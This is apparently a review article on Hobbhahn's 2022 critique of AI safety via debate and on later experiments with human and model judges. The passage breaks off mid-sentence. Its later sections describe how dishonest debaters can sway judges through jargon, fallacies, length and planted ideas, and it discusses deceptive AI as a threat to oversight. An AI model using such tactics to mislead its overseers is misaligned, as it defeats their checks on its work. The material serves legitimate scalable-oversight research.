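# Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 post "The limits of AI safety via debate" and the later evidence

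## The post and the debate proposal it examined

"The limits of AI safety via debate" is a short post by Marius Hobbhahn about a method for training AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. In AI safety via debate, or simply debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the system the judge sides with earns the reward. Hobbhahn listed six conditions he thought had to hold for debate to work. He published the post on 10 May 2022, according to the LessWrong forum's index of writing on the subject, *Debate (AI safety technique)*.

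Hobbhahn wrote the post as his project for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* describes a slightly later edition of the course, with eight weeks of readings and weekly discussions in groups of four to six, followed by several weeks for a project of the participant's choice. Hobbhahn said his project took about five hours, and he asked readers to treat it as food for thought rather than rigorous research. He thought debate was a promising approach and meant his criticism to help the people working on it.

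When he wrote the post, Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen and a serious competitive debater. His CV lists more than fifteen university tournaments as chief adjudicator, which may partly explain why so much of the post concerns judges. A year later he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He was still its chief executive when he testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*).

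### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well, and a system can learn these from human ratings. The paper's example is a simulated robot doing a backflip. For a third kind of task, people cannot tell good work from bad even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions an agent working in computer security and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A rater who cannot see the flaw will reward the flawed work, and the system will learn to repeat it.

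The obvious remedy is a second AI system that points out flaws. But a criticism can be wrong too, and so can the reply to it. Irving and colleagues therefore let the exchange run on as a game:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
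5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick the debater who made the most useful true statement. The debate is mainly for training. After training, users can stop at the second step and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, since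 the judge in this example would have felt sure twice already and changed sides each time.

A debater also may not change answers during the debate. If Alice had responded to the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a better answer than her original one. This rule is odd by the standards of human conversation, where people learn from each other and revise their views, but it keeps debates short. Each debate follows a single line of argument through a debate tree, which is the full set of subclaims, and subclaims of those, that would together justify an answer.

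Honesty should be the better strategy in this game because a false answer gives the opponent something to attack, and the opponent is just as capable and gains only by winning. Both debaters choose which answer to defend, so if the true answer is the easiest to defend, both should end up choosing it. This depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that for the debaters "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offered some evidence for it and said that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. They hoped that, if it does hold, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training methods could then find that equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.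 Comparable capability matters because developers might otherwise choose the unsafe method.

The theoretical case for the game comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H answers questions unaided, it can handle the class called P. If a single AI system proposes an answer x and H merely checks it, the reach extends to NP, the questions for which some x exists that makes H(q, x) true. Add an opponent who picks a reply y, and the first debater wins only if some x survives every possible y:

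∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Every extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

In their example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a very large number, and the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes about thirty rounds. Bob can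 guarantee a win if and only if Alice's total is false.

Irving and colleagues presented this only as an analogy. A polynomial-time program applies its rule correctly every time, and it has no prior opinion about the answer. They wrote that experiments were needed to find out whether people are similar enough to such a program for the result to carry over.

### What the MNIST experiment measured

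Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment of their own. Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so the experiment used pixels instead of sentences. It also let the debaters see something the judge could not, as a substitute for greater ability. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, which they first trained to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It got 59.4% right with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

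Then they froze the classifier and used it as the judge in the game. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named its digit at the start, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, which chose whichever of the two digits it rated as more likely. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four, even though half of the pixels came from the debater trying to mislead the judge.

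Those figures come from games in which the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Irving and colleagues also ran a version where any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so the liar could change its claim during the game. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In the four-pixel game, more than two thirds of the improvement over random pixels came from making the liar commit in advance. This fits the theory, which also relies on debaters being unable to switch arguments, but it means the headline numbers come from the version that is easier for the honest debater.

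The experiment shows very little about human judges. The classifier had no stake in the outcome, and the debate contained no language for it to misunderstand. The debaters could reveal only genuine pixels, so their evidence could not be false in the way a sentence can. They had not learned to debate either. A search procedure with full access to the judge chose their moves, running 10,000 trial continuations before each one. The result does support a narrow point about images, that a digit usually contains more pixels that reveal its identity than pixels that suggest a particular wrong one.

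The closest thing to a test with people was an informal game at OpenAI, which Hobbhahn used to introduce debate to his readers. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The players may say anything, true or false, and each may reveal one real pixel. Hobbhahn described this, somewhat loosely, as showing snippets of the image. In the example, Alice says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, calls it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win, although staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. OpenAI published no win rates for these games and left formal tests for later.

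Random pixels are also a poor baseline for measuring what the opponent contributes. Later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The consultant may know as much as a debater and argue as well. If judges do as well with a consultant as with two debaters, the opponent has added nothing, even though the opponent is the whole reason to expect honesty from debate.

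### Hobbhahn's six assumptions

Hobbhahn thought debate would work well when the debaters and the judge had a broadly similar understanding of the world and similar intelligence, and would fail more often as the gap between them widened. In his main example, you travel to the year 1800 and have to convince a random person that you played Fortnite, an online video game, earlier that day. Your opponent knows as much as you do and argues that you didn't. The listener has never heard of computers or the internet and could not verify that they exist, even if they wanted to. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, replied in the comments that this listener would only have to judge one small subclaim at the end of the debate, and Hobbhahn came to agree.

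The six assumptions, with "judge" for the word "verifier" that Hobbhahn used, are these:

1. The concept under debate breaks down into parts that a judge can verify in a reasonable time.
2. Human judges are capable of understanding the concept in principle.
3. Human judges are well-intentioned.
4. Human judges are impartial.
5. Explaining the true concept is easier than explaining a flawed but simple one.
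6. The AI is not deceptive.

Several of these have a counterpart in the 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and asked whether a judge could follow a dispute over a proof that was thousands of pages long and used mathematics the judge had never seen. Hobbhahn added a blunt list with everyday examples, which Shah answered point by point.

Hobbhahn updated the post twice in response to Shah, first after Shah's opening comments and again after a further exchange. For transparency, he left the original claims in place and marked the additions, so anyone who quotes only the original text will attribute to him views that he gave up. The sixth assumption is the clearest case. Hobbhahn originally called deception the biggest problem for debate, and in the first update it was the one point on which Shah had not yet persuaded him. By the second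 update, the two had agreed that the real question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which was the 2018 proposal's central claim. Hobbhahn had also come to think that refutation was easier than he first supposed.

Hobbhahn's first updates do not always give his final view either. In his first update on the first assumption, he reported an argument of Shah's about claims with several necessary parts, but in the second he wrote that he had misunderstood it. He wrote only one update each on the assumptions about understanding, good intentions, impartiality and simple falsehoods, so those updates give his final view in the post. Overall, he concluded that most of his criticisms were wrong or much weaker than he had thought, and that debate looked better to him than before he started.

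He closed by recommending two kinds of research. The first was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the search for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, including things people cannot check. He saw deception as the main threat to debate, so he wanted a way to tell when a system was deceiving its judge. The second was social science research on the judges. He wanted to know when people choose personal gain over the truth, whether groups judge differently from individuals, and whether someone who strongly believes a falsehood can come to accept the truth. In a 2018 talk that used debate as its example, Amanda Askell had already argued for involving social scientists in this kind of work.

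Hobbhahn first offered the two side by side. In the first update he still valued both but considered technical work such as ELK the better fit, because he had changed whom he pictured as the judge. He had been thinking of ordinary scientists using debate to settle disputed questions, and Shah had persuaded him to think of an alignment researcher who badly wants the right answer. His own career went in a similar direction. At its launch, Apollo Research (2023) named detecting deception in real-world models as the biggest and most tractable step against the danger, and planned to pursue it by testing the models' behaviour and studying their internal workings.

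The demotion of social science looks less justified, because a judge who wants the right answer can still be bad at finding it. Irving, who later moved to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also still treats the human side as part of the problem. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the forum version of a 2025 paper he co-wrote, lists "good human input" among the few things debate still needs.

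## Whether a less capable judge can follow the argument

Hobbhahn's first two assumptions are that a claim breaks into parts the judge can check in a reasonable time, and that the judge can, in principle, understand what the claim is about. To convince the listener from 1800, he argued, a debater would have to establish the existence of electricity, then computers, then video games, then the internet. In a dispute over nature and nurture, he added, a debater might need studies running over several generations to produce firm evidence.

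### One path through the tree

Shah replied that the listener never has to hear the whole case. A complete justification of the Fortnite claim, built only from things a person in 1800 knows or can easily check, might be a tree with 2^1000 nodes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A debate follows one path down the tree to a very specific subclaim, and the listener judges only that. If the opponent denied that electricity exists, the last subclaim might be that two balloons rubbed on hair push each other slightly apart, which the listener can test.

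Suppose every claim rests on two subclaims and the tree is 20 levels deep. It then has 2^20, or 1,048,576, endpoints, and a judge who spent one minute on each would need about two years of nonstop work. A debate takes only 20 steps. At each level, the opponent picks one of the two subclaims to attack, and the other debater defends it with two more. The judge looks only at the single endpoint they reach. Adding a level doubles the number of endpoints but adds only one step to the debate. Even the tree with 2^1000 nodes would take only about a thousand steps, so the debate would be very long but possible.

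Hobbhahn objected that many claims have several necessary parts. To show that you played Fortnite, for example, you have to show both that playing it is possible and that you plausibly did. He asked why the opponent couldn't lose the argument about the first part and then move on to the second. Shah answered that an opponent who does this loses the debate immediately. The opponent can pursue only one line of attack, so it should choose the weakest part. Because the opponent is as capable as the other debater and is trying only to win, the judge has some reason to think the part it left alone was the stronger of the two, even though the judge couldn't explain why that part is true.

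The rule against backtracking also limits how much the judge has to review. If the opponent could go back and try the other branch at every level, the judge would have to review all million endpoints. Hobbhahn accepted the point, although he wasn't sure whether the opponent might be able to backtrack in a larger tree.

The judge's inference works only if the opponent knows which part of the argument is weakest. In an obfuscated argument, a false argument made of many plausible steps, neither debater can locate the flaw. This difficulty is a large part of why debate's early promise for breaking down very complex problems "remained in doubt", as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) puts it. Shah's reply also doesn't resolve Hobbhahn's nature-and-nurture example. If only a study that nobody has run could settle a subclaim, the judge can't check it, however short the path to that subclaim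 is.

Shah's clearest example was chess, with two players of unlimited ability and a human judge who knows the rules. One player says that a certain move wins. To confirm this alone, the judge would have to work through every continuation, which would take until well after the heat death of the universe. Instead, the players can play the game out, and the judge looks at the final position. If the move does win, the player defending it can reach a win against any reply. Players can't take moves back, so each game follows one path through the possible continuations.

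### What the theorems add

The PSPACE result from the 2018 proposal rests on the same idea. A judge who only checks one proposed answer can handle problems in NP, such as sudoku. PSPACE also includes problems such as working out who wins a board game of limited length when both sides play perfectly.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof, which uses the same repeated halving as the prime-counting example. A program with a modest amount of memory can still run for, say, 2^1000 steps. Alice claims to know how the run ends and states what the memory contains at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he says contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After about a thousand rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

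Their own contribution concerns how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define Debate Query Complexity, or DQC, as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, counting both the input and the debate transcript, to be sure of deciding correctly. Their main theorem is:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here f is a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, and "/poly" means the judge also gets a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. So if debate can settle a question efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

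The method, called cross-examination, represents the judge's checking procedure as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice states the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer to that gate, whose length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, and then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

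Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the input. Their formula would give about 43 if the checking circuit had as many gates as the square of the input length. Both numbers are tiny compared with the transcript, which can be enormous because Alice writes out the whole computation.

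The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a known rule without mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether debates between real language models behave this way, and what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or can't see how the judge works. The theorem also measures only how much the judge has to read, not how much they need to know to understand it. Those 23 bits are enough for a judge who already has the circuit diagram and knows what each gate does, but a person judging a subclaim in physics may have no such diagram.

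### Ideas that may be out of reach

Hobbhahn was tentative about his second assumption. He doubted whether anyone has "truly understood" string theory or high-dimensional probability distributions well enough to judge a debate about them with confidence, and he could imagine an idea that is obvious to an advanced AI but that even the smartest people could not understand. Shah was unconvinced, and asked whether they would still fail to understand it if they had a billion years and could examine every step by which the AI had reached it. Hobbhahn asked what use it would be to understand something after the heat death of the universe. Shah answered that it would matter a lot, because if enough reasoning would get a person to the answer, then there is probably an exponentially large tree of reasoning that leads there, and a debate could plausibly reach the same answer by following a single path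 through it.

This argument works only if people are above a universality threshold, the level of ability above which a reasoner could understand anything, given enough time and explanation. Hobbhahn suggested a dog as a better comparison, and asked whether you could teach it quantum physics. Shah thought you might, if over a billion years you first taught it language and logic, and then explained the physics as you would to a person. But he agreed that debate with dogs as judges would fail, because dogs as they are now fall below the threshold. He also conceded that if humans are below it, AI systems will know things that no amount of time would make clear to us, and debate won't help.

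Neither Hobbhahn nor Shah offered evidence about which side of the threshold people are on. Shah's case is an intuition, though a reasonable one, since people can already do the things he would have to teach the dog. Hobbhahn dropped his in-principle objection but still expected practical trouble with problems that take many generations to explain.

Shah's tree lets a judge rule on claim A without looking into claim B, but a later commenter on the post pointed out that the judge still has to know what A means. Many mathematical concepts, such as "schemes", which are basic objects in modern algebraic geometry, take a long time to explain to someone who lacks the background. A judge who doesn't know the concept may also fail to see why a refutation that uses it works. The commenter hoped that such concepts come with "interfaces", so that a debater could tell the judge that a scheme has a certain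 property and the judge could use the property without learning what a scheme is.

That will often be enough until the opponent denies that the scheme has the property. Then the debaters have to argue about the details of the definition, and the judge has to learn at least some of them. Splitting a definition into parts helps less than splitting a claim, because a definition with five parts may make no sense until the judge knows all five. So a path of twenty steps could include one that takes a graduate course to understand.

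### Early experiments with hidden texts

Researchers can test whether a judge gains anything from watching more capable debaters, but many of the early experiments instead tested debate under information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. A judge in that position may improve simply because the debaters quote the text. Hobbhahn worried about a judge who could have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

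The first results were negative. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with short extracts from the passage. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the passage, too little time to read it. They did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments, and worst when they saw neither.

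Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that the two arguments needed to answer each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they added a round of counter-arguments and gave a smaller, selected group of judges five minutes. Judges with only the passage and extracts were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when judges also read the arguments and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant. In both studies the writers were people and the judges could read some of the story for themselves, so the writers' advantage over the judges was mostly extra reading time.

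*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter setup, in which judges could see none of the story except verified quotations chosen by the debaters. Michael said in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), that the researchers had hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

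This shows that an opponent can present evidence that a lone advocate would leave out. It is little evidence about reasoning the judge cannot follow, since anyone who read the story could have followed the arguments. Michael and colleagues warned that on some questions the best play by both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and end in stalemate.

### When the debaters reason better than the judge

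Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, ran the first broad comparison of gaps in information and gaps in ability in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, both sides saw the same material, so the debaters' only advantage was ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength each served as judge.

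When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better after a debate than when it answered unaided. All of them did better still when they could read the article themselves. Without hidden articles, the benefit mostly disappeared. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did better alone. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on these questions, but Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. For Hobbhahn's question, the relevant comparison is with a judge working alone, because a judge that does as well without the debate has gained nothing from the debaters' greater ability.

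Those models are old, and newer ones give a better result. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer still defended the answer it had chosen, but there was no critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant arguing for an assigned answer, and Kenton and colleagues had also tried it alongside their main comparison.

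They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table gives the change from consultancy to debate and the share of problems each model could solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
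| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate for that pair.

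The table doesn't show the pattern Hobbhahn expected, in which debate fails more often as the gap between debaters and judge widens. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained as much from debate as a judge that could solve two thirds of its problems. Elasky and colleagues found instead that debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was little or no better at this than the judge.

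The judges in those two pairs also checked less often. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had verified the solution itself. For gpt-oss-20B the rate was 67–82% under consultancy and 16–31% after a critic had spoken. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges summarised the critic's opinion and treated it as evidence. Both problems occurred in the same two of only five pairs, so it's impossible to say which mattered more. But a future critic far more capable than its judge will easily meet the first condition, so whether the judge checks the solution is more relevant to Hobbhahn's worry.

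When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic would point to an input that broke the program, or to a part of the puzzle that the proposed rule got wrong. A weaker judge can test small claims like these directly, as in Shah's balloon example. Such claims are easy to find in code and logic puzzles, but might not be in a dispute about string theory. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so it was more like a reviewer than an opponent who wins only if the other side loses.

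The judge's own ability still matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that in debates over a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' general ability made no difference. There is now some evidence from people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about wrong prior beliefs, non-experts improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading debates with no hidden text between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

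None of this tests Shah's tree very directly. If debate worked by following a long path down to a small subclaim, the later rounds should matter, and so far they haven't. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

Nobody had trained these debaters to win debates, and training might teach them to make better use of the later rounds. The rules also let them write whatever they liked and didn't require the critic to choose one subclaim and stay with it. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this free-form format directly. None of these experiments took a judge twenty steps down a million-endpoint tree, so Shah's argument about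 such a tree still rests on the theorems and the chess example.

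## Whether the judge's motives and biases decide the outcome

A judge who can follow an argument may still rule for the wrong side, either because they don't care about the question or because they want a particular answer to win. Even a careful judge with no stake in the result can fall for a bad argument. Hobbhahn's third assumption, that judges mean well, is mostly about carelessness and embarrassment. His fourth, that they are impartial, is about interests and loyalties. His fifth, that the truth is easier to explain than a simple falsehood, matters even with the best judges, and he kept some of his doubts about it.

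### Judges who don't care and judges with a stake

In *The limits of AI safety via debate*, Hobbhahn described a judge who wants to finish quickly and doesn't check whether the argument is convincing. He thought this would mostly add randomness to the verdicts, which careful experimental design might fix. He also worried that judges in groups would hide their confusion to avoid looking ignorant, which would favour socially acceptable answers. He wrote that in 2020 a debater arguing that Covid might have come from a laboratory leak would have lost by default, because many social groups treated the idea as taboo.

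Hobbhahn worried that judges might not be impartial, because they also want money and status and like to confirm what they and their group already believe. A judge who cares little about the truth of a question may pick the answer that benefits them financially or helps their party, perhaps without realising why.

Shah agreed that developers should look out for these problems, but he didn't expect them to be especially hard to solve. He asked for a concrete story in which a company got bad feedback this way. He saw debate as a way to check that an AI system is doing what its developer wants, which developers already have good reason to check. Making AI systems say only true things is a different goal, which he thought would take a cultural shift in what society wants from AI.

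Hobbhahn suggested that an AI might say things that suit the judge but not the judge's manager, or that a company's leaders and its safety team might favour different debaters. Shah replied that if the leaders want their AI to deceive them, technical work won't save anyone and the company needs better leaders. He didn't see why he should care if they merely tolerate some exaggeration. Hobbhahn then called both of his own objections mostly irrelevant, though he could still imagine human biases occasionally disturbing the results.

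In reply, Shah explains why a company wants accurate verdicts, but the judges may have other priorities. Training could require a huge number of judgments, and judges paid by the task gain by finishing quickly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid online judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, and set a minimum time for each turn of the debate. They still excluded 31 of 400 submissions (about 8%) because the judges had failed a check on the story or had read faster than 400 words a minute. A company could catch such judges with similar checks.

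A judge's stake in the answer is harder to deal with, because it pushes their errors in the same direction every time. Even the alignment researcher whom Shah pictured as the judge could have a stake, for example if the question is whether their own safety method works. I know of no debate experiment in which judges stood to gain from a wrong answer, so the case for setting this worry aside still rests on Shah's argument about incentives.

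### Simple falsehoods

Hobbhahn's examples of simple falsehoods were that rent control solves a housing crisis, that tariffs benefit the economy of the country imposing them, that immigrants steal jobs, and that autocrats act as they do simply because they are evil. Each takes one sentence to explain, but correcting it takes some knowledge of economics, history or incentives, so a debater trying only to win would choose the simple falsehood. He didn't think choosing smart judges would be enough, because even the smartest people probably hold many intuitive beliefs that closer study would show to be wrong.

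Shah replied that the opponent doesn't have to give the judge the full explanation. It can call the story a simplification and name one thing the story implies that is wrong. The first debater then has four possible answers:

1. It can argue that the story doesn't imply this.
2. It can argue that the implication is in fact true.
3. It can agree that the story is too simple, but argue that the true explanation leads to the same answer.
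4. It can concede the debate.

Suppose the first debater says that tariffs make a country richer because people buy from local firms instead. The opponent could reply that, by this reasoning, a steel tariff should help local carmakers, but it makes them pay more for steel. A judge can follow this without studying trade theory. If the first debater chooses the third answer, it has to drop the simple story and defend the claim about tariffs in some other way.

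This works only if the judge can see that the implication is wrong. Someone who has believed the simple story for years may believe its implications too. Hobbhahn mentioned televised debates and well-intentioned scientists who keep a wrong belief even after hearing the truth explained. Shah agreed that getting this right was important, and said it was not obvious whether people do.

Hobbhahn was mostly persuaded about well-intentioned judges with clear incentives, but less so about the general public. He remained more sceptical than Shah that debate would always lead to the most rational answer, which he attributed to a slight difference in how rational they thought even the smartest and best-intentioned judges are. Neither had data on this in 2022, but several experiments have since tested ordinary people.

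### Judges who start out wrong

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges gave an initial opinion on a claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones, and then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant. The AI systems could draw on scientific sources.

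Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics about equally, with mainstream judges improving from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. The paper's abstract instead reports debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the lead for sceptics is not statistically significant. The lead was large for mainstream judges mainly because their accuracy fell after they talked to a consultant.

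The two groups started only about two points apart, so the sceptics' general outlook had hardly affected their answers to these particular claims. The judges' confidence mattered more. Judges who began with a wrong answer and less than 40% confidence ended up right after 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for those who began wrong and at least 70% confident. This is some support for Hobbhahn's point about stubborn scientists.

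Carro and colleagues tested the effect of false beliefs more directly. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken belief about a general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge then decided a narrower dispute, such as what US policy on supersonic aviation was in the 1970s. The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. Reading a debate produced the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% mentioned earlier, while judges who dealt with a consultant showed no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%).

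The improvement is real, but 57.6% is far from reliable. With only two answers to choose from, random guessing would be right half the time, and more than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to that level. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would have to discard most verdicts.

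Working harder doesn't necessarily help judges either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers spend several weeks checking GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching online, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those were wrong. The experiment had no opposing AI. Debate has an advantage here, because a judge can't just defer to the AI when two equally capable systems disagree.

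### A manipulative style that nobody answers

The most direct evidence that a debater can mislead judges comes from Liu and colleagues, who staged 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the judge read only the debate. In 64 of the debates, one side tried to exploit a particular bias by planting an idea early, writing at greater length, using logical fallacies or adding professional-sounding jargon. In the other four, neither side did this.

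Among 369 judges, the manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Length had the highest estimate, but the longer version also contained an extra supporting reason, so it may have persuaded judges partly by its content.

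Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and rebuttals, leaving the other side's turns unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent was therefore answering the original speech, which the judge never saw, and couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon in the new one. But Shah relies on debaters to point out what is wrong with the other side's case. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures how far a style can move judges when nobody exposes it. An opponent who could respond might reduce the shift, but might also start using the same tricks.

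The way Liu and colleagues selected debates probably also made the effect larger. They first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges, and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away.

Weak evidence suggests that exposing the manipulation would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, and some may simply have called the side they had already rejected biased.

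Judges were also right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference might therefore be due to two of the mysteries being harder rather than to speaking order.

### Juries and AI judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could ask several. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to Carro and colleagues, who tested the idea.

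When Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%, the highest of any method the study used with human judges. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after people in the discussion groups read the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over. This gives developers little reason to prefer a discussion to a vote, though it doesn't quite test Hobbhahn's worry about embarrassment, since the groups were small and a neutral coordinator ran them.

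How much a majority vote helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If each judge had an independent 57.6% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of seven judges would be right about 66% of the time, and a vote of 101 judges about 94%. But if all the judges got the same 57.6% of questions right and fell for the same falsehoods on the rest, a jury of any size would score 57.6%.

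*SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI models judging whether answers are correct, expresses the same point as a formula for the variance of a jury's error:

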